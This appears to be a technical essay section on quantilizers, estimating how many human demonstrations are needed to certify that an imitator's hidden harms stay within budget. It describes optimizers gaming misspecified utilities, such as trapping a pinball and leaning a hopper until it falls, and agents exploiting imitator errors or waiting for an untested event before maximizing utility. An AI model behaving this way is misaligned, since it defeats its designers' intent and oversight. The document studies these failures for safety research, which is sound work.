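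These base models are all AI systems built to do tasks well rather than to imitate people, so the gains over a human-like base could be quite different. A rough calculation still suggests why a moderate q gets much of the benefit. If utility under the base follows a normal distribution, the average of the top tenth is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the top hundredth and 3.37 for the top thousandth. So q = 0.1 gets about half the improvement of q = 0.001, and the first table shows that certifying it takes a hundredth as many demonstrations for the floor and a ten-thousandth as many for an identity test.

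For most tasks, q = 0.1 seems a sensible target. The main exception is a task at which the base distribution rarely succeeds. If one attempt in a thousand works and a perfect judge can recognize it, a quantilizer succeeds with probability 0.001/q, which is only one in a hundred at q = 0.1.

### How the largest datasets compare

The table below lists some of the largest collections of human behaviour from 2025 and 2026 that have a published count. The robotics figures come from Ye and colleagues. The AgentNet figure comes from *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which used 22,625 of AgentNet's human-labelled tasks, and the VideoCUA figures come from *CUA-Suite* (2026). The last column shows the smallest q that the floor allows if B = 0.01, h is negligible, and the designer uses every demonstration for the test and none for training.

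| Dataset | What it records | Hours | Demonstrations | Smallest q at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-100K | First-person video | 100,405 | 2.01 million clips | 0.00015 |
| AgiBot World Beta | Robot arms | 2,976 | 1 million | 0.0003 |
| RealOmni | Handheld grippers | not given | 789,800 | 0.0004 |
| ABC-130K | Robot arms | 3,591 | 130,700 | 0.0023 |
| AgentNet | Computer use | not given | 22,625 | 0.013 |
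| VideoCUA | Computer use | 55 | about 10,000 | 0.03 |

All six datasets meet the floor for q = 0.1, even after the floor doubles to cover h. The robotics datasets also meet it for q = 0.01, but the computer-use datasets fall somewhat short.

The hidden-harm bound is much harder to meet. At q = 0.1, a million demonstrations are enough only if k is at most about a million, or 20 bits. Demonstrations in AgiBot World Beta average about 11 seconds, so 20 bits allows less than two bits per second for everything that varies, including the room, the objects in it and the person's movements. AgentNet has about a fortieth of the demonstrations needed even for k = 10⁶.

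Companies have larger collections, which they usually measure in hours. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, then ran a second stage that included more than 7,200 hours from its own robots. Generalist AI trained *GEN-1* on half a million hours of real-world data. NVIDIA holds a million hours of human demonstrations with head and hand tracking, and released a tenth of them in November 2026, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

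The average demonstration lengths in the table range from 11 seconds for AgiBot World Beta to 180 seconds for Egocentric-100K, so a million hours is 20 million to 340 million demonstrations. For k = 10¹² and q = 0.1, the hidden-harm bound requires a billion demonstrations, so NVIDIA's whole collection would be too small by a factor of 3 to 50. A designer who searched only the top tenth of the imitator's actions would need about 300 million, which the collection might just reach. An identity test would need a trillion demonstrations, or about three billion hours of recording at 11 seconds each.

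An hour of video is also less useful than an hour of demonstrations on a robot. Video of human hands contains no robot commands, and O'Shei notes that it also lacks joint torques, tactile feedback and information about any particular gripper's limits. Someone has to translate each human movement into a robot movement before a test can compare the two. Errors in that translation count towards ε and don't shrink as the dataset grows.

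Even recordings made on robots contain errors that may exceed the allowance. Ye and colleagues ran automatic checks on 10,208 hours of robot data, some of it simulated, and flagged 1.3% of it as invalid. Most of the flagged data failed a check that the recorded position of the robot's hand matched its joint angles. Some of those flags may reflect a wrong model of the robot rather than a bad recording. But at q = 0.1 the allowance is 0.1%, so the designer would have to reduce the error rate to well below what these checks found. Otherwise, an imitator could match the recordings exactly and still differ too much from the people it imitates.

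Counting steps instead of tasks doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed. If each task takes H steps, the error per step can be at most s/H, so the floor rises from 3/s demonstrations to 3H/s steps. Even if the steps were independent, which they aren't, that would still be 3/s demonstrations of H steps each. For example, *CUA-Suite* names ScaleCUA, with about two million screenshots, as the largest earlier open dataset for computer use, but the number of screenshots overstates the number of demonstrations.

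### Carey's experiments

The quantilizers Carey trained in 2019 show how these numbers work out in practice. Their three tasks were modified games in which the agent's utility function differed from what the designer wanted.

- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach a finish line quickly, but the utility function rewards being far to the right. The optimizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish.
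- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward without falling. The utility function rewards leaning forward at the ankle, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the agent should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely. The utility function is the game score, and the optimizer used the trick.

Carey ranked the human trajectories by the utility function and trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction q. The reported values of q are inconsistent. The methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The discussion also mentions a quantilizer with q = 0.01, so the figure's values are probably right.

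Even if all m trajectories were available for a test, the test couldn't rule out an imitation error of 3/m. If costs run from 0 to 1, an error of that size can raise the expected cost by as much as 3/(mq).

| Task | Trajectories m | Trajectories in the top 1% | Added cost allowed at q = 0.01 | Added cost allowed at q = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.027 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 38 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
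| Video Pinball | 380 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.063 |

These figures are the same whether the agent selects before or after it learns to imitate. If it trains only on the top fraction q, its imitation error is not divided by q, but it has only qm relevant demonstrations, so the floor on that error is still 3/(qm). For Video Pinball at q = 0.01, the agent had about four games to learn from, and the data could not have ruled out a hidden cost close to the maximum.

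In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the optimizer on the designer's true objective. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, and those with larger q did about the same. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the part of the objective missing from the utility function there could only be a cost.

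Collecting more data would have taken little time, at least for Hopper. Two people produced its trajectories in about four hours. At that rate, the 30,000 trajectories needed to bring the floor's added cost down to 0.01 at q = 0.01 would have taken about 31 hours.

But the Hopper agent would have failed the test anyway. The people controlled each of three joints with keys that applied a force of −1, 0 or +1. The trained networks predicted probabilities for those three values, and the agent then applied the *average* predicted force, which could be a value no key produced, such as 0.3 or −0.6. Almost all of the agent's trajectories therefore have probability zero under γ, and the total variation distance between the agent and the people is close to 1. This means the cost bound didn't apply to the Hopper agent, which was the quantilizer that did best against imitation.

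## What training on demonstrations guarantees without a test

A test has to work however people behave, which is why the number of possible actions k matters so much. Learning theory narrows the possibilities in advance by assuming that one model in a set Π of candidates, the model class, exactly matches what people do. This assumption is called realizability. For a neural network, Π contains one model for every setting of the weights.

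Realizability rules out most of the cases that make testing require so many demonstrations. Harm was hard to detect because a person might avoid any scattered set of actions. With k = 10¹² actions, a class that included a model for every person who avoids some thousandth of them would need about e^(8 billion) models. A smaller class omits nearly all of these people, so its guarantee doesn't cover them.

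### The guarantee for log loss

The log loss of a model on a demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did. Minimizing the total log loss selects the model that makes the whole record most likely. Foster and colleagues proved that if Π is finite and contains the human policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the selected imitator satisfies

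D² = Σ (√γ̂ − √γ)² ≤ 2L/m, where L = log(|Π|/δ).

D² is the squared Hellinger distance, and the sum runs over whole trajectories. Neither the number of steps H nor the number of actions k appears separately. All m demonstrations can go into training, because none have to be held out for a test.

To prove this, consider one wrong model at squared distance D² from the human policy. Training can prefer the model only if it gives the demonstrations at least as high a probability as the human policy does, so that the ratio of the model's probability to the human policy's is at least 1. For a single demonstration, the square root of this ratio averages Σ√(γγ̂) = 1 − D²/2. For m independent demonstrations it averages (1 − D²/2)^m, which is at most exp(−mD²/2). The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is at most its average, so the ratio reaches 1 with probability at most exp(−mD²/2).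 Summing this bound over all the models in Π with D² above 2L/m gives at most δ. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the bound is no weaker for long trajectories than for short ones unless they need a larger class of models.

### Two routes to the cost bound

Total variation distance is never more than D, an inequality that Foster and colleagues list among their tools. So ε ≤ √(2L/m), and keeping ε within the error allowance s = qB − h takes

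m ≥ 2L/s².

A more direct route takes far fewer demonstrations. Write √γ̂ as √γ + (√γ̂ − √γ) and square it. Since (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y², every trajectory satisfies

γ̂ ≤ 2γ + 2(√γ̂ − √γ)².

Multiply by a cost between 0 and 1 and add up over all trajectories. The imitator's expected cost is then at most 2h + 2D², which is at most 2h + 4L/m. A quantilizer that selects whole trajectories multiplies this by at most 1/q, so its expected cost is at most (2h + 4L/m)/q. It stays within budget if

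m ≥ 4L/(qB − 2h).

With q = 0.01 and B = 0.01, qB is 10⁻⁴. If h is negligible, the direct route takes 4L × 10⁴ demonstrations and the route through total variation takes 2L × 10⁸, which is 5,000 times as many.

The difference arises because squared Hellinger distance, D², depends on where the errors fall. It is at least ε if an imitator puts probability ε on actions people never take, but only about ε² if the same amount of error consists of Paninski's small nudges, which barely raise a quantilizer's cost bound. A guarantee that D² ≤ 10⁻⁴ therefore allows nudges that add up to a total variation distance of 0.01, but at most 10⁻⁴ of probability on actions people never take. If the designer converts the guarantee to total variation, they have to assume the whole 0.01 could be harmful.

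Foster and colleagues state a similar inequality in their Lemma 3.1, but with D² in place of 2D², which is too small. Suppose the imitator causes some harm with probability 0.04 and people cause it with probability 0.01, and the two otherwise behave alike. Then D² is about 0.0102, so the printed bound is 0.02 + 0.0102 = 0.0302, which is less than 0.04. With 2D² the bound is 0.0405, so the corrected inequality holds narrowly. The correction changes the constants in their results but not the rates.

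Doubling h is not always necessary. The triangle inequality, applied to the square roots of the probabilities, gives an imitator cost of at most

(√h + D)² ≤ h + 2√(2hL/m) + 2L/m.

The requirement becomes m ≥ 2L/(√(qB) − √h)², which is valid for any h below qB. With h = 10⁻⁵ and qB = 10⁻⁴, it requires 4.3L × 10⁴ demonstrations, compared with 5L × 10⁴ from the simpler formula.

The middle term also explains an apparent conflict with another result of Foster and colleagues. They proved that when demonstrators act randomly, a learner's shortfall in reward can shrink no faster than √(σ²/m), where σ² measures how much the demonstrators' own choices make their reward vary. For a harm that people cause with probability h, σ² is about h, so the slow term remains but is small when people rarely do harm.

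### How large L is for a real model

For a network with N weights stored in b bits each, Π has at most 2^(bN) members, so L is about 0.69bN. In the table, qB = 10⁻⁴, δ = 0.05 and h is negligible. The last row omits constants and logarithms.

| Model class | L | m through total variation | m directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million candidate models | 17 | 3 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10⁵ |
| 10,000 weights of 16 bits | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁹ |
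| A billion weights of 16 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Any behaviour at all, k = 10¹² | 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row comes from a result of Foster and colleagues for policies with a separate entry for every pair of situation and action. For these policies, L is of order k, and training needs more demonstrations than an identity test does. So the bounds from learning theory require fewer demonstrations only when the policy class is small.

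NVIDIA's million hours of recordings might hold 340 million demonstrations. At q = 0.1, even that many would allow L to be only about 85,000, enough for roughly 7,700 weights of 16 bits each, while language models have billions of weights.

Counting weights is probably much too pessimistic, since many settings of the weights behave almost identically. Foster and colleagues instead use a covering number, which counts only models that differ noticeably. For a model that applies a softmax to d fixed features, D² is then of order d/m, up to logarithms. Nobody has a comparably tight figure for large networks, and they describe the generalization of neural networks as an active area of research. A designer could make L small by fine-tuning only a few thousand weights of a pretrained model, but it is then harder to believe that any setting of those weights matches people exactly.

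The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best model in the class. If training stops with an average log loss that exceeds the minimum by e, the guarantee on D² loosens by 2e. For qB = 10⁻⁴ the simpler formula needs D² ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁵, so e must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ nats per trajectory. If the demonstrator's answers have 100 bits of entropy, the average log loss is at least 69 nats, so training would have to get within about one part in three million of the minimum.

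The log loss on fresh demonstrations is, on average, the entropy of human behaviour plus the KL divergence of people from the imitator. The designer doesn't know the entropy, so can't work out the divergence from the loss. A loss of 70 nats could mean an excellent imitator of unpredictable people or a poor imitator of predictable ones.

Foster and colleagues ran experiments in which the demonstrator was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture, so the assumption held by construction. Human demonstrators have no architecture to copy, so the assumption isn't guaranteed in this way for them. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. It did grow on a third task, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences needed a more complex network, as measured by the size of its weights, so L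 increased with the length of the task.

### When no model in the class matches people

Without realizability, log loss can pick a bad imitator even though Π contains a good one. Suppose Π contains only two models. A copies people perfectly, except that it gives zero probability to a harmless quirk that people show once in 10,000 decisions. B copies people half the time and does something harmful the other half. A hundred thousand demonstrations will almost certainly include the quirk, which makes A's log loss infinite. B's log loss is finite, so training selects B, even though its squared Hellinger distance from people is 0.59 and A's is about 10⁻⁴.

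Foster and colleagues' bound for this case adds the term 2 log(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far people are from the best model in the class. For model A, χ² is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Making every model give some probability to everything isn't enough to avoid the problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that even with well-behaved probabilities, the trained imitator's squared Hellinger distance from people can be of order H times that of the best model in the class. For a text of H = 1,000 tokens and qB = 10⁻⁴, the best model's squared Hellinger distance might have to be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

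In principle, the data contain enough information to avoid the factor of H. Rohatgi and colleagues avoid it with a different estimator, but that estimator requires a min-max optimization that is impractical for large models. They also prove that no objective that adds up a loss over tokens can avoid the factor. Their most practical modification of log loss achieves a factor of roughly H, but it needs the demonstrator's probability for each action. A larger model teaching a smaller one might supply those probabilities, but human demonstrators can't.

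Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) showed in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that if KL divergence measures both the final error and the misfit of the best model, training multiplies the misfit by only a little more than 1. The factor moves to the part of the error that shrinks with more data, which is now of order H log|Π|/m, so training needs more demonstrations. They proved that this dependence on H is unavoidable for KL divergence. Since D² is at most the KL divergence, their guarantee can also be used in the cost bound. The exchange looks worthwhile because a designer can collect more demonstrations more easily than make a model class fit people better, although the misfit term usually grows with H too, as KL divergence adds up over the steps.

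Robots often violate realizability in a simpler way. People move continuously, but many robot models choose from a finite list of movements, so they can only match a person's movements after rounding. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) studies this rounding, which is called quantization but is unrelated to quantilizers. For any learner in a broad class, the paper constructs a task on which the average loss per step is at least of order 1/m plus the rounding error. If the demonstrators act randomly, 1/√m replaces 1/m. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the rounding error.

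They also constructed a rounding scheme whose average error on the demonstrator's own actions is tiny, but the agent that uses it loses a constant amount of reward at every step, even with unlimited data. Rounding each movement to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values is safer, but their positive results assume that rewards change gradually with the action, and a hidden cost may not. Having people demonstrate with the same discrete controls as the agent would remove the mismatch.

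### Copying people without their mistakes

So far γ has included people's accidents. A designer might prefer to imitate what people would do without them, since that would lower h. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, showed that recorded demonstrations are a poor way to learn this. In their model, the demonstrator follows a clean policy but at each step has a fixed chance of drawing its action from a noise distribution instead. Even a learner that knows this chance and the noise distribution may need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H to learn the clean policy.

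If a demonstrator has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 1,000 steps, only about one demonstration in 23,000 contains no slip, and the number of demonstrations needed grows by about the same factor. Early slips also take the demonstrator to states that the clean policy would rarely visit.

If the learner can query the same fallible demonstrator in the states it reaches itself, as in DAgger, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with H. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7, with a demonstrator that erred 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems. In both cases, the interactive method did much better than training on recordings when the demonstrator was noisy, but the two methods performed similarly when it was not.

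The designer of a quantilizer loses less by counting accidents as part of γ and accepting the higher h. The exponential penalty arises only when the designer wants better behavior than that of the people in the recordings.

### What an optimizer can do with the error that remains

Training with log loss reduces KL(human‖imitator), which is an average over the actions people take. It penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out actions people take, but only lightly for allowing actions they never take. If the imitator gives those never-taken actions a total probability of β, the divergence may be as small as about β.

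Cohen and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that the agent's divergence from the person can be infinite, no matter how small the person's divergence from the imitator is. The proof is the earlier example of an agent copying an imitator's tiny mistake.

A quantilizer is much less exposed to this than an agent that maximizes reward under a KL limit. Let β = 10⁻⁶, and suppose the utility function ranks the wrongly allowed actions first. A 0.01-quantilizer takes one of them with probability 10⁻⁴, while a reward maximizer allowed the same KL divergence, 4.6 nats, can take one with probability 0.38. More demonstrations also hardly help the reward maximizer, because its risk falls only roughly as 1/log(1/β), while the quantilizer's falls in proportion to β.

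In the Mixtral experiment, such a budget, set at 10 or 20 nats, covered a whole conversation of 256 tokens. The agent playing the teacher accumulated most of its divergence in its first few silent turns. After that, the imitator also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget fixed, silent replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance that the agent will behave like the imitator.

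With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, the plain imitator won 84.7% of comparisons against the 10-nat agent, and the 10-nat agent won 82.3% against the 20-nat agent. The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little.

They also proved that more training data may not help, even when the model class contains the human policy. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian one, which weights every computable model by its simplicity and by how well it fits the record. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some event E first happens and then maximizes the agent's utility. If this second model takes Δ more bits to specify, it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both fit the record equally well until E happens, so the second model's relative weight doesn't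 fall. An agent that waits for E can then maximize utility while diverging from the imitator by about Δ bits, however much data the imitator was trained on.

As the record grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but extremely slowly. The argument is weaker for a quantilizer. If Δ is 50 bits, a 0.01-quantilizer raises the chance of this behaviour from 2⁻⁵⁰ to at most about 10⁻¹³. Other models in the mixture could add to that chance, and quantilizing each step separately could multiply it by up to 1/q at every step.

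### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that keeps every model that remains plausible given the record, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the human policy γ is among them, the resulting γ̲ never gives an action more probability than people do, so γ̲(a) ≤ γ(a) for every action a. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent hands the decision to a person with the remaining probability, η.

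When the agent does act, it quantilizes the distribution γ̲(a)/(1 − η). The usual cap then gives

Q(a) ≤ γ̲(a)/((1 − η)q) ≤ γ(a)/((1 − η)q),

so its expected cost is at most h/((1 − η)q). The additive term ε/q has disappeared. As in Taylor's original bound, costs need no upper limit, because the agent can't take an action that people never take.

For h = 10⁻⁵, q = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the bound is 0.00125, compared with 0.101 for an ordinary imitator with ε = 10⁻³. The agent acts only a fraction 1 − η of the time, so the expected cost, including decisions that go to people, is at most h/q + ηh.

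In the trading example, suppose two models remain plausible, one equal to the human distribution and the other to the faulty imitator that rigs the price 5% of the time. The minimum probabilities are then the overlap between the two models, so η is their total variation distance, 0.04. The imitator's error now makes the agent ask for help, and with q = 0.1 the agent rigs the price in 10.4% of the decisions it makes itself, compared with 50% when it quantilized the faulty imitator.

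The agent asks more often when many models remain plausible. If every action is given zero probability by at least one of these models, then γ̲ is zero everywhere and the agent always asks. The agent also asks more often when trajectories are long. Two models that differ by 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, on actions that only one of them allows, differ by 0.63 over the whole trajectory, so an agent that selects whole trajectories would ask at least 63% of the time.

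To keep the human policy in the set with probability 1 − δ, the agent may discard a model only when that model's share of the weight falls below a threshold α, which must be less than δ times the human policy's initial weight. If all models start with equal weight, log(1/α) must exceed L, so a large class needs just as much evidence as before. Until the agent has that evidence, though, it asks more often instead of causing more harm.

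The agent's requests become rarer. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. If that sum is C, the request probability can exceed 10% at most 1,000C times and 1% at most 1,000,000C times, but the proof doesn't show that C is small.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build this imitator at scale. The exact version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible ones, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could miss the model that matters. The guarantee still assumes realizability, meaning that some model in the class matches people. If none does, every surviving model may allow something that people never do, and the agent could do it without asking.

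*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an imitator stops acting when the environment changes in ways that make its training unreliable. One version of its guarantee applies to policy classes that lack the demonstrator's policy. This guarantee weakens gradually as the best policy in the class becomes more likely to depart from the demonstrator's at any point in a trajectory, measured in the worse of two environments. It covers only deterministic demonstrators, who always do the same thing in the same state, and a quantilizer with such a demonstrator as its base would have little to select from.

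## Testing only for costs that can be recognised

A designer can restrict what might count as harm, instead of restricting what people might be like, as learning theory does. A test in total variation has to cover all 2ᵏ sets of actions, because any of them could be the harmful one.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study tests that check only some of these sets. They fix a family F of yes/no functions, each of which flags a set of actions. The fooling distance, written φ here, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the set flagged by any one function in F. If F contains every yes/no function, φ equals the total variation distance ε. For a smaller family, φ can be much smaller than ε.

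### Which functions the cost bound needs

Suppose some function in F flags exactly the harmful actions, which have cost 1. By the definition of φ, the imitator then does harm with probability at most h + φ. Quantilizing multiplies this probability by at most 1/q, so the expected cost is at most (h + φ)/q. This is the earlier bound with φ in place of ε, so the designer now needs φ ≤ s. If costs can take any value between 0 and 1, the bound still holds as long as F contains the function "costs more than t" for every level t, because the expected cost is the average over t of the probability that the cost exceeds t.

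If a function f in F flags every harmful action, the expected cost is at most (p + φ)/q, where p is how often people do anything that f flags. This holds even if f also flags some harmless actions, so F doesn't need a function that flags only the harmful ones. For example, it may be very hard to recognise medical treatments that would cause a rare illness years later, but easier to recognise treatments that use a drug at ten times its normal dose. If all the dangerous treatments use such a dose and doctors almost never prescribe one, a function that flags the dose is enough.

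Comparing the agent with the ideal quantilizer requires a richer family F. Suppose people do some harm once in 1,000 decisions, always through low-ranked actions, and the imitator does it equally often but through top-ranked ones. If F contains only the function that flags this harm, φ is zero. With q = 0.01, the ideal quantilizer Q never does the harm, while Q̂ does it in one decision out of ten, which still satisfies the bound h/q = 0.1.

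The earlier proof about two quantilizers shows what is missing. When Q̂ stops earlier, multiplying its inequality by the cost and adding up gives

q(Σ Q̂(a)c(a) − Σ Q(a)c(a)) ≤ Σ ŵ(a)c(a)(γ̂(a) − γ(a)).

The selection weight ŵ(a) multiplies the cost, so F has to contain functions of the form "harmful and ranked above t". When Q stops earlier, the same argument requires functions of the form "harmless and ranked above t". If F contains both kinds for every t, the expected costs of the two agents differ by at most φ/q. These additions enlarge F only a little, since a ranking can divide a list of m actions in only m + 1 places.

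### How many demonstrations the test needs

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how flexible F is. A standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. It is the size of the largest set of actions such that, for every subset, some function in F flags the actions in that subset and none of the others in the set.

- Rules of the form "trades more than x shares" have VC dimension 1. No such rule can flag the smaller of two trades without flagging the larger.
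- Rules that compare a weighted sum of n features with a cutoff have VC dimension n + 1.
- A family of N functions has VC dimension at most log₂N, because splitting d actions in every way takes 2ᵈ functions.

Bun and colleagues show that order (d + log(1/δ))/φ² demonstrations are enough to detect a fooling distance of φ, with failure probability δ. The number of possible actions, k, doesn't appear in this bound. For each function in F, their test compares the share of demonstrations it flags with the share of the imitator's probability it flags, and it rejects if any gap exceeds φ/2. Because the test estimates each gap directly, making it tolerant enough to accept every imitator with half the forbidden error takes only a constant factor more demonstrations. In total variation, the same tolerance raises the number from order √k to almost order k.

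The bound d/φ² holds for every imitator. A sharper one uses the Rademacher complexity of F, which measures how well F can fit random noise. To compute it, we draw m actions from the imitator and label each +1 or −1 by a coin toss. Counting a flag as +1 and no flag as −1, we find the strongest correlation, positive or negative, between the labels and any function in F. The complexity is the average size of that correlation over many repetitions. If it is at most φ/16, m demonstrations plus order log(1/δ)/φ² more are enough. If it exceeds 4φ, and m is at least some constant over φ², every test needs at least order √m demonstrations.

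The lower bound comes from another birthday argument. We draw m actions from the imitator, toss a coin for each, and suppose people choose only among those that came up heads. Because F can fit noise, some function in it probably separates heads from tails, so φ is large. But a sample of far fewer than √m demonstrations contains almost no repeated actions that could reveal that φ is large.

The number of demonstrations needed can lie near either end of this range. On the order of √d/φ² are enough for the family of rules that each flag a union of d intervals on a line, but some other families with VC dimension about d need at least order d.

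Bun and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of samples is enough to test against all circuits of any fixed polynomial size. For circuits with a million logic gates, describing each gate takes about 44 bits, 20 for each of its two inputs and 4 for its type, so d is at most 44 million. For φ = 10⁻³, the test needs on the order of 4 × 10¹³ demonstrations. That is far too many to collect, but far fewer than the 10²¹ needed for an identity test in total variation on answers with 100 bits of variety.

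### Harms are rare among people

When d = 1,000 and s = 10⁻⁴ (the allowance for q = 0.01 and B = 0.01 if h is negligible), the general bound gives d/s² = 10¹¹ demonstrations.

Most of these demonstrations go to measuring common behaviour precisely. It takes on the order of 10⁸ demonstrations to tell whether people do something 50% or 50.01% of the time, but only 30,000 to find out that people hardly ever do something the imitator does once in 10,000 decisions. When h is negligible, a harm can go unnoticed only in the second case, where the imitator does something people hardly ever do.

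A test can take advantage of this. It looks for a function in F that flags at least s of the imitator's probability but none of the m demonstrations, and rejects if it finds one. If F contains a harm that people never do and the imitator does with probability s or more, the test always rejects. Now suppose people match the imitator. Any one function that flags at least s of the probability misses all m demonstrations with probability at most (1 − s)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−sm). With N functions in F, the chance of a false alarm is at most N·e^(−sm), and this is below 5% if

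m ≥ (ln N + 3)/s.

For a family of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions and s = 10⁻⁴, that is about 7 million demonstrations. For families with infinitely many functions, such as weighted sums with a cutoff, a theorem of Haussler and Welzl replaces ln N with a term of order d log(1/s). Ignoring constants, this gives about 10⁸ demonstrations for d = 1,000, a thousandth of the general bound. If people occasionally do the harm, classical bounds on relative deviations give a number of the same order, provided h is small compared with s.

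This test also accepts imperfect imitators. If, for everything F can flag, people do it at least half as often as the imitator does, then doubling m keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

### Training a discriminator

Even with enough demonstrations, the test may take too long to run. Nobody can check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions one at a time, and Bun and colleagues have fast algorithms only for particular families. For weighted sums of n features, the running time of the known methods is n raised to a power of order 1/φ², ignoring logarithms. With φ = 10⁻⁴, the exponent is around 100 million.

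The practical substitute is to train a classifier to tell human actions from the imitator's. Bun and colleagues show that if half the actions come from each source, the best classifier in F is wrong with probability ½(1 − φ). At φ = 10⁻⁴ that is 49.995%, barely better than guessing. If a trained classifier beats guessing on fresh data, this is proof that the imitator differs from people. Failure to beat guessing proves little, because the training may have missed the best function in F.

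Training a discriminator for accuracy also does little to make it detect rare harms. If the imitator uses slightly more commas than people do, learning that difference will improve the discriminator's accuracy much more than learning about something that happens once in 10,000 decisions.

The online discussion of Taylor's proposal in 2015 already contained a better objective. One commenter saw no tractable way to build an agent that does well against every cost function, and suggested considering only costs that can be computed efficiently and learned. A designer could then train the cost function and the quantilizer in parallel. The person who replied suggested a game that doesn't need a cost function, and credited the idea to the commenter's post on mimicry. In this game, a second system bets, at some odds, that an action came from the AI and not from the base distribution.

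The cap on a quantilizer's probabilities tells us what the odds should be. Let the bettor win 1 for each correct accusation of the AI and lose 1/q for each false accusation of a person. If it accuses whenever the action is in a set S, then over one action from each source it earns on average

P(S) − γ(S)/q,

where P is the agent's distribution. The bettor can't profit from any set exactly when the agent obeys the cap γ(a)/q. If a bettor that can use only the sets in F never earns more than η on average, the agent's expected cost is at most h/q + η for every harm in F.

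With q = 0.01, the bettor loses 100 times as much on a false accusation as it earns on a correct one, so it can't profit from a small difference in punctuation. It has to find things that the agent does more than 100 times as often as people do. The game doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed, though. To show that the bettor earns at most B, the designer still needs evidence about things that people do with probability around qB.

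*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the demonstrator help the AI to imitate them. An evaluator guesses whether a person or an AI performed a task. The AI tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to pass for the AI while still doing the task properly, which pushes people towards behaviour the AI can copy. If the evaluator can recognise catastrophic consequences, it can treat them as a sign that the AI acted, because a person would be very unlikely to cause them. The system can then reject any action the evaluator attributes to the AI.

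For a quantilizer, this would reduce the imitator's error by changing γ itself. The designer would then need new evidence about h, because people trying to act like a machine may cause different accidents from people just doing their jobs.

### Harms that a judge can see

If F contains a single function, and a reviewer or a program can compute it by looking at the action, the designer needs no human demonstrations. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the imitator's own rate of harm, and the designer can measure that rate by sampling the imitator as many times as the computing budget allows. For q = 0.01 and B = 0.01, the rate must be at most 10⁻⁴, which 30,000 samples, all harmless, establish with 95% confidence.

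It may be easier to judge the finished quantilizer. If about 300 of its actions are sampled and all are harmless, this shows that its cost is at most 0.01. If it picks the best of 100 candidates each time, producing those 300 actions still takes 30,000 samples, but the reviewer has to read only 300. But the result holds only for the utility function tested, while a bound on the imitator's rate covers all utility functions.

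*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to a language model's answers to a fixed prompt. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a probability from yes/no trials. If all n sampled answers are harmless, the interval's upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) for confidence 1 − α, or about 3.7/n at 95%. This is slightly more than 3/n because the interval is two-sided, which leaves only α/2 for error at the upper limit.

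In four experiments with small open models, sampling found no harmful answers, and the upper limits were between 0.038 and 0.284. The limits are loose because each run had a budget of only 1,000 tokens, which the formula implies was enough for between 11 and about 95 answers.

The new method in the paper instead gives lower limits on the probability of a harmful answer. It builds a tree of possible answers, uses the model's activations to choose promising branches, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Because it counts only those answers, the total can't exceed the true rate. For a question about how to rob a bank, it showed that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful answer with probability at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at one setting. If a utility function ranked such answers first, a 0.01-quantilizer would give one with probability at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. Because the search can miss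 harmful answers, a lower limit can disqualify an imitator but can't certify one.

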